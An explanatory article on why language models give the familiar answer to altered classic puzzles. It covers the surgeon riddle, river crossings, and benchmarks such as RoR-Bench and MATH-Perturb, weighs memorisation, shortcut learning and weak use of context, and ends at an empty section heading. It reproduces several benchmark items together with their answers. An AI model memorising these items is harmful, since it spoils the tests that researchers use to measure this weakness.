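# When language models answer the familiar problem instead of the one they were given

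## What the failure looks like and how it came to notice

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their users have noticed a weakness with well-known questions. For example, a user changes one fact in a famous riddle so that a different answer becomes correct, and the model gives the answer to the original riddle.

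The surgeon riddle shows this most plainly. *When a stereotype dumbfounds* (Morehouse, Kurdi and colleagues, 2022), which reports a set of psychological experiments on the riddle, gives the usual wording. A father and his son are in a car accident and the father dies. At the hospital, the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's own son. The listener has to explain how that is possible. The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, but 82% of people in a nationally representative American sample did not think of her.

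Now change the text. An "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father" says that he can't operate because the boy is his son, and the user asks how this is possible. There is nothing left to solve, because the text says outright who the surgeon is. Yet in a conversation shared from Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral AI, the reply to exactly this question was that the surgeon is the boy's mother, followed by a remark about gender bias. (The shared page bears the date 29 May, without a year or a model version.)

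The accident version is a *classic problem*, meaning a riddle, puzzle, dilemma or textbook case that appears many times in training text together with its standard answer. The version with the father spelled out is an *altered problem*. "His mother" is the *template answer*, which is the classic problem's standard answer given to an altered problem that calls for a different one.

The template can also influence an answer less obviously. In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (simonw, 2025) published a reply to the same question from Claude Sonnet 4, then a new Anthropic model. It proposed that the boy has two fathers, the surgeon and "the man who died in the crash", rather than answering "mother". The crash and the dead man come from the classic riddle and aren't in the question. When Willison asked why the surgeon couldn't just be the boy's dad, the model agreed that he could. Whether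 "two fathers" counts as a template answer is up to the grader, because it doesn't contradict the question but explains a puzzle that the question doesn't contain.

### Context, stored knowledge and priors

A model's *context* is everything it has to read before it answers, including the operator's instructions, the question, any documents and the earlier turns of the conversation. The model splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It computes these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed during an ordinary conversation. Its *stored knowledge* is what it learned in training and holds in those weights. Each new token depends on both the context and the weights, so nobody can divide an answer into parts that come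 only from the context and parts that come only from stored knowledge.

A *prior* is how likely the model takes an answer to be before it weighs the particular facts in the context. The word comes from Bayesian statistics, where a simple rule says how facts should move it:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (how well the facts fit answer A ÷ how well they fit answer B)

Suppose that a surgeon, a boy and the words "he's my son" make "mother" 99 times as likely as "father". If the prompt also states that this surgeon is the boy's father, "mother" is impossible, so the 99 is multiplied by zero. However strong the prior, the template answer has no chance of being right once the decisive fact gets its proper weight. Models don't carry out this calculation as such, but it gives a standard for judging what they write. A *stale prior* is one that fitted the training data but no longer fits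 the facts in the context.

A user who types a famous riddle slightly wrong may have misremembered it, in which case the classic answer is the helpful one. The word "emphatically" makes that unlikely in the surgeon example, but many altered problems are less emphatic.

### Three situations that resemble one another

Stale priors also occur outside riddles, as does an error that looks the same but doesn't involve training text. There are three situations to distinguish.

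- **An altered problem.** The text says that the surgeon is the boy's father, and the model answers "his mother".
- **A knowledge conflict**, in which the context states a fact that contradicts stored knowledge. The instructions name a president who took office after the model's training ended, and the model goes on naming the previous one.
- **A revised fact.** A user puts a meeting on Tuesday and later moves it to Thursday, and the model, when the user asks for the day, answers Tuesday. This is an *old-value error*.

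The example of the president has a real counterpart, which Breunig (2025) pointed out in *Claude's System Prompt*. In its standing instructions to Claude, Anthropic wrote that Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and that the model's knowledge ended in October 2024. Anthropic had to supply the fact because the model could not have learned it.

In all three cases the context contains the right information, but the model gives an older or more familiar answer. The causes can differ, though, and so can the right behaviour. The surgeon in the altered riddle is fictional, so the riddle doesn't contradict any facts about the world that the model learned in training. The model has to detect that a familiar method of solution no longer applies. In a knowledge conflict, the context may itself be false. A model that follows every document will repeat a forger's claims as readily as a correct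 update, so some resistance is useful. In the meeting example, both days appear in the conversation and neither is in the weights. Familiarity with a famous text therefore can't explain that mistake, but the distance between the two messages might.

A good result in one situation is therefore weak evidence about the others. Training on thousands of altered riddles could teach a model to look for the twist in riddles without improving how it handles changed appointments.

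### From water jars to chatbots

People do something similar. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which he gave people three jars of known size and asked them to measure out an amount of water. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, the solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). The same recipe solved several more problems. Luchins then set a problem with jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The recipe still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but 23 − 3 does the job in one step. People who came to this problem fresh generally saw the short way, while most of those who had practised the recipe kept using it. The recipe fails on a later problem, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, and many practised solvers found no answer, although 28 − 3 is enough. Psychologists call this the Einstellung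 effect, after a German word for a mental set.

Luchins's findings clearly resemble the surgeon transcripts, but he knew exactly what his subjects had practised, because he had set the practice problems himself a few minutes earlier, and he could compare them with people who had not practised. A chatbot user doesn't know how often the surgeon riddle appeared in a model's training data and can't test a copy trained without it.

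By 2024 examples from chatbots were circulating widely, and many involved river crossings. In the classic puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage in a boat that carries only one of them at a time. The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle* reported a version with two chickens and a boat that holds one person and two animals. One crossing is enough, but models sometimes proposed five. The economist Alex Tabarrok posted another version on X, which stated that the farmer did not need to cross at all, but GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, laid out nine crossings. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, argued that language models have no common sense and no ability to plan. A few shared screenshots are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and The Decoder's article also noted that models could sometimes solve the puzzle when the prompt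 contained different clues.

A correct answer could also come with an explanation taken from the familiar problem. In a thread on the Straight Dope message board, *Ask ChatGPT how many r's are in the word strawberry*, a user reversed the surgeon riddle so that the mother dies in the accident. ChatGPT correctly answered that the surgeon is the father, but then explained that the twist is our assumption that surgeons are male. That explanation fits the original riddle but makes no sense in this version, where the surgeon is a man. Someone who checked only the final answer would have missed the mistake.

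### The first collections

In May 2024 a GitHub user began collecting such prompts in *Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024). By version 0.3, in January 2025, the collection had grown to several dozen, many of them from other users. Its introduction compares the failure to the Einstellung effect and adds that one would expect a computerised reasoning system to be free of it. Some entries remove the difficulty from a classic problem, some make it impossible, and some reverse its goal. The examples below come from the collection, and the answers follow from the wording and a little arithmetic.

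| Classic problem | What the altered version changes | Answer to the classic | Answer to the altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley problem | The five people on the track are already dead | Contested; many people pull the lever | Leave the lever alone, since pulling it kills the one living person |
| Monty Hall | Two doors hide cars and one a donkey; the host reveals a car | Switch: it wins 2 times in 3 | Stay: it wins 2 times in 3 |
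| Schrödinger's cat | The cat is dead when it goes into the box | Alive with probability one half | Alive with probability zero |
| Measuring with jugs | Jugs of 6 and 12 litres, target 4 litres | A sequence of pourings | Impossible, because pouring yields only multiples of 6 |
| Bridge and torch | The second-fastest walker takes 3 minutes instead of 2 | 17 minutes | At least 20 minutes, so the 17 that the prompt demands are out of reach |

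The Monty Hall row shows how a familiar answer can be wrong for a changed puzzle. The player's first choice hides a car two times in three, and in those cases the only other closed door hides the donkey. Switching is the right answer to the classic puzzle, but here it makes the player more likely to get the donkey. cpldcpu noted that most models still recommended switching.

The collection is suggestive but loose evidence. Comments such as "most LLMs" or "all tested" come without model names or counts, and the author concedes that the wording of at least one entry, a variant of the unexpected hanging, leaves room for interpretation. The harsher comments date from 2024 and describe the models of that year. The same document reports that models had improved steadily, especially since OpenAI's o1, which introduced what is now usually called *extended thinking*. In this mode, the model writes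 a long chain of reasoning before its answer and can correct a false start on the way. To follow the trend, cpldcpu set up a scored evaluation on a subset of the prompts.

Williams and Huckle (2024), in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, reported scores on a similar set of questions in the same month. They wrote 30 questions they judged easy for an adult, put them to seven models in April 2024, and marked the answers by hand without knowing which model had written them. Twelve of the 30 are puzzles built to resemble famous ones. In one, the game-show host opens no door and only asks whether the player would like door 2 instead. All three doors are equally good, but Claude 3 Opus identified this as the "Monty Hall problem" and advised switching. In another, four people must cross a bridge by torchlight, but the usual limit of two at a time is missing, so all four can cross together in 10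 minutes.

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score, 38%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 35%. Gemini 1.0 Pro came last with 16%. Fourteen people who took the quiz online averaged 86%. None of the seven models had extended thinking. The models often gave the solutions to the original puzzles, which Williams and Huckle attributed to overfitting, meaning that the models had adapted too closely to their training text.

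Those percentages are weaker evidence about template answers than they seem. Eighteen of the questions test other things, such as counting letters or telling left from right. The set includes only questions that at least one of the models got wrong, which lowers the scores. Answers could earn partial credit, so a score of 38% does not mean that the model answered 38% of the questions correctly. With only 30 questions, the uncertainty is also large, with a range of 23% to 55% for GPT-4 Turbo. Most importantly, Williams and Huckle did not also ask the unaltered versions, as later paired benchmarks do, so they could not tell whether a model was misled by familiarity or can't solve that type of puzzle at all.

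In a follow-up, the models asked clarifying questions and received answers before trying again. GPT-4 Turbo rose to 52%, and Llama 3 70B rose from 27% to 47%. Part of the gain may come from the answers themselves, since a helpful reply to "is there a limit on how many can cross?" reveals the trick.

### What a published transcript can establish

By 2025 Anthropic was addressing the weakness in Claude's system prompt, the text that an operator places ahead of the user's first message. Breunig found an instruction there for Claude to quote every premise of a classic puzzle word for word before going on, in case it was a new variant. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggests reading such prompts as lists of things a model used to do before someone told it not to.

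In a second transcript (simonw, 2025), Willison tested the instruction by giving Claude Sonnet 4 that one sentence as its system prompt and asking again about the emphatically male surgeon. The model copied out the question, including the words "the boy's father", correctly described how it differed from the traditional riddle, and then proposed two fathers, an adoption or a stepfather as the explanation. It wrote that there was no mystery only after three more prompts, the last of which told it to think step by step. One conversation can't show how well the instruction works in general, but in this case the model can't have overlooked the changed words, because it had copied them out.

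A transcript like this proves that the failure occurs and shows what it looks like, but not how often it happens. People post the replies that amuse them. If a model fails on a riddle once in twenty attempts, and twenty users try it once each, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them gets a failure to share. Asking the same model again may not reproduce the answer. Williams and Huckle set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, to zero wherever they could, but outputs from every provider still varied.

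A transcript doesn't reveal the cause of the error, because different causes can produce the same words. A model that answers "mother" to the surgeon riddle could be repeating a memorised text, using a method it chose because the problem superficially resembled a familiar one, or failing to use a fact it read.

Later successes are just as hard to interpret. Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, describes a development cycle in which a company first addresses an observed behaviour through the system prompt, so a chatbot can improve on a famous example without any change to the underlying model. The examples are also public and can end up in the next model's training text. Williams and Huckle anticipated this for their own questions and proposed giving a model the first part of a question to see whether it predicts the rest suspiciously well. Without some such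 check, it is hard to tell whether a model that now answers "his father" to the question about the emphatically male surgeon is reading more carefully or was trained on the question.

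## Three explanations and what each predicts

When a model answers "his mother" to a question that names the boy's father, researchers usually blame memorisation, shortcut learning or weak use of the context. They often use these terms interchangeably, although each is a different claim about the model.

*Memorisation* means reproducing a particular text or solution seen in training. On this account, the opening of the surgeon riddle triggers recall of the stored riddle and its answer. *Shortcut learning* means choosing an answer or a method by surface features that usually, but not always, go with it. A model trained on thousands of short stories ending in "How is this possible?" may answer with a twist whenever a story ends that way, even if the story has never been published. *Weak contextual integration* means processing a stated fact without giving it enough weight to determine the answer.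 The words "the boy's father" affect the model's computation, but too little to outweigh a strong expectation.

Each can occur without the others. A model that has memorised the surgeon riddle could get altered versions of it wrong, yet correctly answer an altered version of a riddle written last week. A model with a habit of looking for twists would get both wrong. Old-value errors, such as giving the old day for the rescheduled meeting, require neither a memorised text nor a riddle-like cue. *When Context Changes* (2026) studies these errors and reports that 331 of 333 wrong answers from the small open model Qwen2.5-7B were earlier values of the same item that appeared in the prompt.

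More than one of these explanations can also apply to the same wrong answer. Memorisation and shortcut learning explain where the answer comes from, while weak contextual integration explains why a plainly stated fact didn't prevent it. For example, a model may have memorised a solution and also given too little weight to the fact that was changed.

This makes it hard to trust the labels that published studies give to wrong answers. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested models on 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles and described the typical wrong answers as memorised solutions. But a general habit of solving such puzzles in the usual way would produce many of the same answers.

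### Shortcuts that work until the data change

The theory of shortcut learning comes largely from image recognition. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate it with a small experiment in which they trained a neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When position no longer matched shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position.

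Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules that a network can learn by how widely they generalise. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but not on new examples from the same source. A shortcut also works on those new examples, but fails on examples that differ systematically. The intended rule works on all of them. Memorising a riddle's answer is close to overfitting, so this scheme suggests using a new riddle of the ordinary kind, with a real twist, to tell memorisation from a shortcut. A model that only memorises has no answer to retrieve, but one that has learned the shortcut of looking for a twist will do well. An altered riddle can't separate the two, because both lead to a wrong answer.

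Altered problems closely resemble cue-conflict tests in vision research. In one, a picture has the outline of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant, and standard networks label it an elephant. The altered surgeon riddle likewise looks like one problem but contains the decisive fact of another.

Geirhos and colleagues also point out that relying on some features makes a network insensitive to others, and that some networks' decisions depend on a single pixel. A strong shortcut therefore involves some weak contextual integration. But if a shortcut is to blame, the model should overlook facts mainly where a familiar cue is present, whereas a model that uses context poorly in general should also overlook them in plain text that resembles nothing famous.

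### Answers pulled towards common text

Language models are trained to predict the next word in Internet text, which is called autoregression. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that this training should affect the models' accuracy even on tasks that have nothing to do with probability. Accuracy should be higher when the task is common in training text, when the correct answer is a likely piece of text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is likely.

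They tested this on eleven tasks with the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had no extended thinking. One task was decoding shift ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common online, where people use it to hide spoilers. A shift of 12 is rare but no harder to undo. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. From a shift of 12, it produced a fluent but almost entirely wrong sentence, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

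An arithmetic example is even closer to an altered problem. GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4 when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6, but the correct answer is 490.2.

The likelihood of the answer had a large effect. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. In reversing lists of words, it scored 97% when the answer was likely and 53% when it was unlikely. The likelihood of the input had a weaker effect. In encoding messages with a shift of 13, GPT-4 scored 21% on likely sentences and 11% on unlikely ones, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

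McCoy and colleagues explain the pull of likely answers with Bayes' rule. The best answer is the one with the highest value of

P(input given answer) × P(answer)

With a cipher, only one answer fits the input, so the first factor should be zero for every other answer, and it shouldn't matter how common the answers are. But a neural network's estimates rarely reach exactly zero, so the second factor still influences the result.

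In the surgeon riddle, the statement that the surgeon is the father should reduce the 99 to 1 odds for "mother" to zero. If the model instead only divides the odds by 50, they still favour "mother" by about two to one. The model then returns the template answer even though it gave the changed fact considerable weight. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behaviour should look as if it did this calculation, not that it does it.

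This is a mechanism for weak contextual integration, but it doesn't explain where the 99 comes from. It could come from one riddle copied ten thousand times or from ten thousand different riddles with similar twists. *Embers of Autoregression* therefore can't show whether a template answer comes from memorisation or from a shortcut.

It also claims only that unlikely cases are harder for models, not that they are impossible. In a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early model with extended thinking. It scored about as well on rare tasks as on common ones until the tasks became harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with the letter *i*, it sorted them more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely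 answers to 92% for the most likely. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so the percentages are out of date, but the comparison is easy to repeat on newer ones.

### Four tests

Four kinds of test could distinguish the explanations. Researchers can retell the altered problem in a new setting with the same logic and answer (a *reworded control*). They can measure how well a model has memorised the classic text by having it continue it from the opening, as Williams and Huckle proposed. They can tell the model that the wording is correct. Or they can look for the changed fact in the model's internal state (the numbers it computes while processing the prompt). The predictions below assume that each explanation acts alone.

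| Test | Memorisation | Shortcut learning | Weak contextual integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded control | Errors mostly disappear, because the text no longer matches | Errors disappear only if the retelling also removes the cue, such as the riddle form | Errors continue wherever another strong expectation competes with the stated fact |
| How well the model knows the classic text | The better it knows a text, the more template answers it gives to the altered version | Little connection among problems of the same form | No connection; errors also occur where there is no classic text |
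| A statement that the wording is correct | Little change | Little change, unless the statement itself becomes a cue for trick questions | Some improvement, if it gives the stated facts more weight |
| The changed fact in the internal state | No firm prediction about the fact, but the stored solution should be active | Faint or missing where the model settles on a method | Present, and strengthening it changes the answer |

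None of these tests is decisive alone. A retelling may change the difficulty of a problem as well as its familiarity. A famous riddle is likely to be both well memorised and a typical example of its kind, so a link between memorisation and template answers could partly reflect a shortcut. To separate the effects of memorisation and shortcuts, researchers would have to compare riddles of similar form that the model has memorised to different degrees.

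The internal-state test needs a way to establish that the model has taken in the changed fact, and the simplest is to read its written reasoning. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a model judge read the first 15 paragraphs of each chain of thought and decide whether it reflected the conditions of the problem. By this measure, Qwen3-32B with extended thinking took in the conditions in 96% of its attempts on 80 altered puzzles, but only 38% of those attempts were correct. If the judge is reliable, failure to notice the change can't explain most of these errors. But a model may also note a condition and then decide that the writer made a mistake, which is a different failure from giving the condition too little weight.

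A more direct method is to train a *probe*, a small separate classifier, to recover a fact from the model's internal numbers. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that a probe sometimes recovered the right item from the context when the model chose the wrong one. Pushing the internal state in a direction derived from the probe could also change the model's choice, as weak contextual integration predicts. But the model's later steps may be unable to use what the probe can extract.

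A probe that finds nothing is just as hard to interpret. In *Lost with a Map* (2026), none of the tested readouts recovered the current value of a revised item with more than 56% accuracy, close to chance. The paper concludes only that those readouts failed, not that the model lacked the information. Both studies concern facts set within a prompt, so they show how the test works but not what happens inside a model that answers the surgeon riddle.

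### The typing-error objection

We have assumed so far that a model should take the altered words literally. But if the writer altered them by mistake, the template answer is a sensible correction.

People make such corrections constantly. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) gives the example "the mother gave the candle the daughter", which readers often take to mean that the daughter got the candle, as if "to" had dropped out. Linguists call this noisy-channel inference. The reader considers both how likely each possible message was beforehand and how likely it was to produce the words received. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) found that estimates of these probabilities help predict how acceptable people find sentences such as "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sound fine but make no sense.

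Language models do something similar. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), the December 2022 version of ChatGPT read 92% of sentences like the candle example non-literally. It did so less often for "the mother gave the daughter to the candle". The literal reading is just as absurd there, but a non-literal reading would mean the writer had added a word by mistake rather than dropped one. People show the same difference.

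A calculation makes the objection precise. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that 1,000 people type a version of a riddle. Of these, 999 mean the classic, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistyping it into exactly the altered form. One person means the alteration and types it correctly. The model sees the altered form and has to work out which kind of writer sent it:

- mistyped classics: 999 × 1/1,000 = 0.999
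- intended alterations: 1
- chance that the writer meant the alteration: 1 ÷ (1 + 0.999) ≈ 50%

Although the words are clear, the literal reading is only about as likely to be intended as the classic problem. If the prompt reliably guarantees that the wording is correct, there are no mistyped classics left, and the chance that the literal reading is intended rises to 100%. A guarantee that rules out only nine in ten mistyped classics raises it to about 91%.

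The result depends heavily on how easily the altered form could arise by accident. *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (2014) models a typist who gets each word right with a fixed probability and spreads the mistakes evenly over similar real words. If one word in a hundred goes wrong and each word has 20 similar ones, a particular slip has a 1 in 2,000 chance, and two particular slips together about 1 in 4 million. When the altered form would take two slips, the literal reading is almost certain, even if only one writer in 1,000 intends the alteration. A writer is more likely to forget a whole condition than to make several particular slips, so the objection is stronger for the bridge puzzle without the limit of two people at a time.

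The typing-error view predicts that template answers should disappear in a reworded control, because there is no famous original that the writer could have meant. It also predicts that they should be more common for better-known riddles. Memorisation predicts both results too, so neither test can distinguish the two explanations. A better test is to tell the model that the problem contains no typing errors, because a model that is correcting supposed errors should then stop. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *Recitation over Reasoning* and found that most of the loss in accuracy remained.

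In their reasoning, models sometimes justify their answer by assuming that the problem contains a typing error. Jang and colleagues describe a model that read the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typo and went on to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs. This was a poor inference, because a writer is very unlikely to add such a statement by accident.

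### Rational on average, wrong in the case at hand

A broader defence, which doesn't depend on typing errors, is that if nearly every text that looks like a riddle is one, treating such texts as riddles is a good policy given the training data. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Riddle Riddle* that, whatever one calls the behaviour, the models still aren't checking whether the problem requires a trick.

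The example of the 1,000 writers shows how a good policy can still produce wrong answers. A model that always gives the classic answer is right for the 999 people who meant the classic problem and wrong for the one who didn't. A model that takes every prompt literally is also wrong for about one person, who meant the classic but mistyped it. The two policies would therefore be about equally accurate in ordinary use, but on a benchmark made up entirely of deliberate alterations, the first would score 0% and the second 100%.

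"Rational given the training data" means that a policy does well on average over the cases that shaped it. Such a policy can still give the wrong answer to the question the writer asked. Every shortcut, as Geirhos and colleagues use the term, does well on the data that produced it, so calling a template answer rational in this sense doesn't rule out shortcut learning.

If models are inferring what the writer meant, emphatic wording or a guarantee should also make template answers rarer, and irrelevant strain on the model should make no difference. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) found that models, including GPT-4o, misread implausible sentences as plausible ones more often when they had to do arithmetic at the same time, even though the arithmetic carried no information about the writer's meaning. A defender of the inference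 explanation could reply that people also fall back on expectations when they are busy, but that reply relies on limited capacity and comes close to conceding weak contextual integration.

There is still a good case for answering the classic riddle when the change is small, the classic is famous and the prompt gives no sign that the change was deliberate. But if the user is about equally likely to have meant either version, the model should mention both or say which one its answer assumes. The calculation does not justify silently replacing the question and answering with full confidence.

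## Experiments that change one fact in a classic problem

A paired test gives a model both the classic problem and its altered version. If the model reliably solves the first and reliably fails the second, the change of wording probably caused the failures, rather than a general weakness at such problems.

### How a paired test works

One such test is RoR-Bench, a set of Chinese-language problems that Yan and colleagues released in April 2025. In one of the classic problems, two cars leave cities 300 km apart at the same time and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after 300 ÷ 130 hours, or about 2 hours and 18 minutes. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet.

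Making and running a test like this takes five steps.

1. The researchers choose classics that models already solve. A model that can't handle two approaching cars has no solution to misapply.
2. They change as few words as possible, but enough to make the old method useless. Yan and colleagues didn't let their annotators merely replace 60 km/h with another speed, because the same division would still give the answer.
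3. They make sure that the altered problem has only one reasonable answer. Yan and colleagues ruled out asking how to cut a triangular cake into four pieces, which has too many right answers. They also ruled out a running race in space where nobody can hear the starting gun, because readers would have to guess what else is different there.
4. They put every question to the model several times, since its answers vary from one run to the next.
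5. People or a model judge (a language model that marks other models' answers) compare the answers with a key.

The *paired gap* is the accuracy on classics minus the accuracy on their altered versions. If a model solves 90 of 100 classics and 50 of the altered problems, the gap is 40 points. The *template rate* is the share of answers to altered problems that are template answers. If 30 of the model's 50 wrong answers repeat the solution to the classic, the template rate is 30%. A third measure, the *loss rate*, is the share of solved classics that the model gets wrong in their altered form:

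loss rate = pairs with the classic right and the altered version wrong ÷ pairs with the classic right

The loss rate depends on which problems the model solved as well as how many. In the example, the 50 altered problems it solved might all be versions of classics it also solved. It would then have lost 40 of its 90 successes, or 44%. But if 10 of those 50 were versions of the 10 classics it failed, it would have lost 50 of 90, or 56%. When a study reports only the two averages, dividing the gap between them by the accuracy on classics gives the lowest possible loss rate.

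### Elementary problems with one phrase changed

For RoR-Bench, 17 annotators collected classic problems from brain-teaser blogs and sets of children's puzzles and then altered them. Six moderators checked the results. The final set has 158 text pairs. About half are arithmetic, geometry or probability problems, and the rest are logic puzzles. Another 57 pairs are about images. Yan and colleagues tested 23 language models on the text pairs, two of them both with and without extended thinking. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

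Accuracy on the text problems fell by an average of 51.96 percentage points. The table shows results for six of the models, in percent or percentage points.

| Model | Extended thinking | Classics | Altered versions | Paired gap | Lowest possible loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 86.46 | 22.66 | 63.80 | 73.8 |
| OpenAI o1 | Yes | 86.08 | 29.87 | 56.21 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | No | 80.89 | 26.59 | 54.30 | 67.1 |
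| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 77.34 | 26.83 | 50.51 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | No | 72.91 | 21.26 | 51.65 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 35.31 | 13.16 | 22.15 | 62.7 |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, solved 86.46% of the classics and 22.66% of the altered versions, a gap of 63.80 points. At least 73.8% of its successes on the classics (63.80 ÷ 86.46) therefore disappeared when the decisive fact changed. The share could be as high as 89%, because some of its altered successes may have come on problems whose classics it had failed.

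The gap can mislead when a model solves few of the classics, as the last row of the table shows. Qwen2.5-7B has by far the smallest gap, but it solved only about a third of the classics and lost at least 63% of that accuracy. Its small gap therefore doesn't show that it reads more carefully than the other models.

With 158 problems, these scores have some sampling error. The standard error for a proportion *p* measured on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), or about 3.3 points for DeepSeek-R1's score on the altered problems and 2.7 points for its score on the classics. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 95% margin for the gap between them is a little over 8 points either way. Asking each question five times reduces the randomness of individual answers but doesn't add new problems. The 64-point gap is far too large to be explained by sampling error, but the two-point difference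 between DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini (24.94%) on the altered problems is too small to show which is better.

Yan and colleagues also counted a problem as solved if any of the five attempts was right. By that measure, DeepSeek-R1 solved 92.41% of the classic problems but only 34.81% of the altered versions. It failed nearly two thirds of the altered problems on all five attempts, so bad luck in individual runs doesn't explain the gap either.

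Unsolvable problems account for little of the gap. Some of the altered problems have no solution, and a model might reasonably answer as if every exercise had one. The car problem is a mild example, and a more extreme one involves finding the odd ball with a balance that doesn't weigh accurately. Yan and colleagues counted 32 unsolvable problems among the 158, and DeepSeek-R1 recognised only 3.13% of them. Leaving them out would raise its score on the altered problems only from about 23% to about 28%.

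In one classic problem, a boat that sails at 15 km/h in still water spends 8 hours going downstream from A to B in a current of 3 km/h, and the solver must find how long the return takes. The boat covers 18 × 8 = 144 km and returns at 12 km/h, which takes 12 hours. In the altered version, the boat *drifts* downstream, so it covers only 3 × 8 = 24 km and the return takes 2 hours. OpenAI's o1 still added the two speeds and answered 12. It made the same mistake with "floating" in place of "drifting", but noticed the difference when the problem used both words, so it was able to solve the altered problem. This is what one would expect if the model gives the changed fact some weight, but too little.

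On the image pairs, accuracy fell by 35.21 percentage points on average, but the size of the drop varied widely between models. GPT-4.5 Preview fell from 91.23% to 17.89%, while Amazon's Nova Pro fell from 60.35% to 51.58%. Many of the images are famous optical illusions. When Yan and colleagues read the answers, they found that the OpenAI models with the largest drops were much more likely to begin by naming the illusion.

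### Whether the altered problem is simply harder

Models could also score lower on the altered problems than on the classics because the altered problems are harder. In addition, researchers pick classics that models solve, but a few of those successes are luck and won't carry over to the altered version. This makes the gap in scores slightly too large even if familiarity plays no part.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) addressed part of this problem in *MATH-Perturb* by adding a control. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a widely used collection of American school competition problems, and had twelve doctoral students write two new versions of each. The first version changes details such as the numbers, so the answer is different but the original method still works. The second makes an equally small change to the text, but the original method no longer works. If models had only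 memorised final answers, they should get both versions wrong.

They tested 18 models released up to December 2024. The last column of the table counts only problems for which the model solved the original or the version with new details.

| Model | Extended thinking | Original | New details, same method | New method needed | Solved an easier version but failed the hard one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
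| o1-mini | Yes | 94.27% | 94.98% | 78.49% | 56 of 274 (20%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes | 92.47% | 91.04% | 78.14% | 56 of 268 (21%) |
| GPT-4o | No | 67.03% | 62.01% | 39.43% | 113 of 207 (55%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 64.52% | 58.42% | 38.71% | 115 of 203 (57%) |

Changing the numbers made little or no difference to the two strongest models, so they weren't just recalling answers. One of the weaker models, MetaMath-13B, clearly showed the pattern that memorised answers leave. Its developers had trained this open model on rewritten versions of problems from the public training part of MATH. It solved 32.32% of the original problems from that part, but only 7.32% when the details were changed. On problems from the other part of MATH, it did badly on both versions. o1-mini solved 93.90% of the original problems from the training part and 93.29% of the changed ones.

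The drop on the hard versions is more difficult to interpret. Huang and colleagues designed these versions to require deeper mathematics, so a model could fail them because it isn't good enough at mathematics. To estimate how often models failed because they reused the old method, they read 20 error cases by hand. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, meaning that the model carried over an assumption or technique from the original problem. With so few cases, the true share for o1-mini could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 65%. If 40% is right, about 9 of every 100 answers o1-mini gave to the hard versions were wrong because of memorisation, and about 13 were wrong for other reasons.

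Most of the altered problems in RoR-Bench are no harder than the originals, and many are easier. For example, a problem about a boat takes less arithmetic when the boat drifts than when it sails. Added difficulty is therefore a weak explanation for the large gaps between scores on the original and altered problems. The much smaller gaps in *MATH-Perturb* don't contradict this, since competition problems already require a model to work through the details, whereas it may answer a children's puzzle without doing so. But the two studies also differ in language, models and marking, so comparing them can't establish why the gaps differ in size.

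### Ambiguous puzzles and unreliable marking

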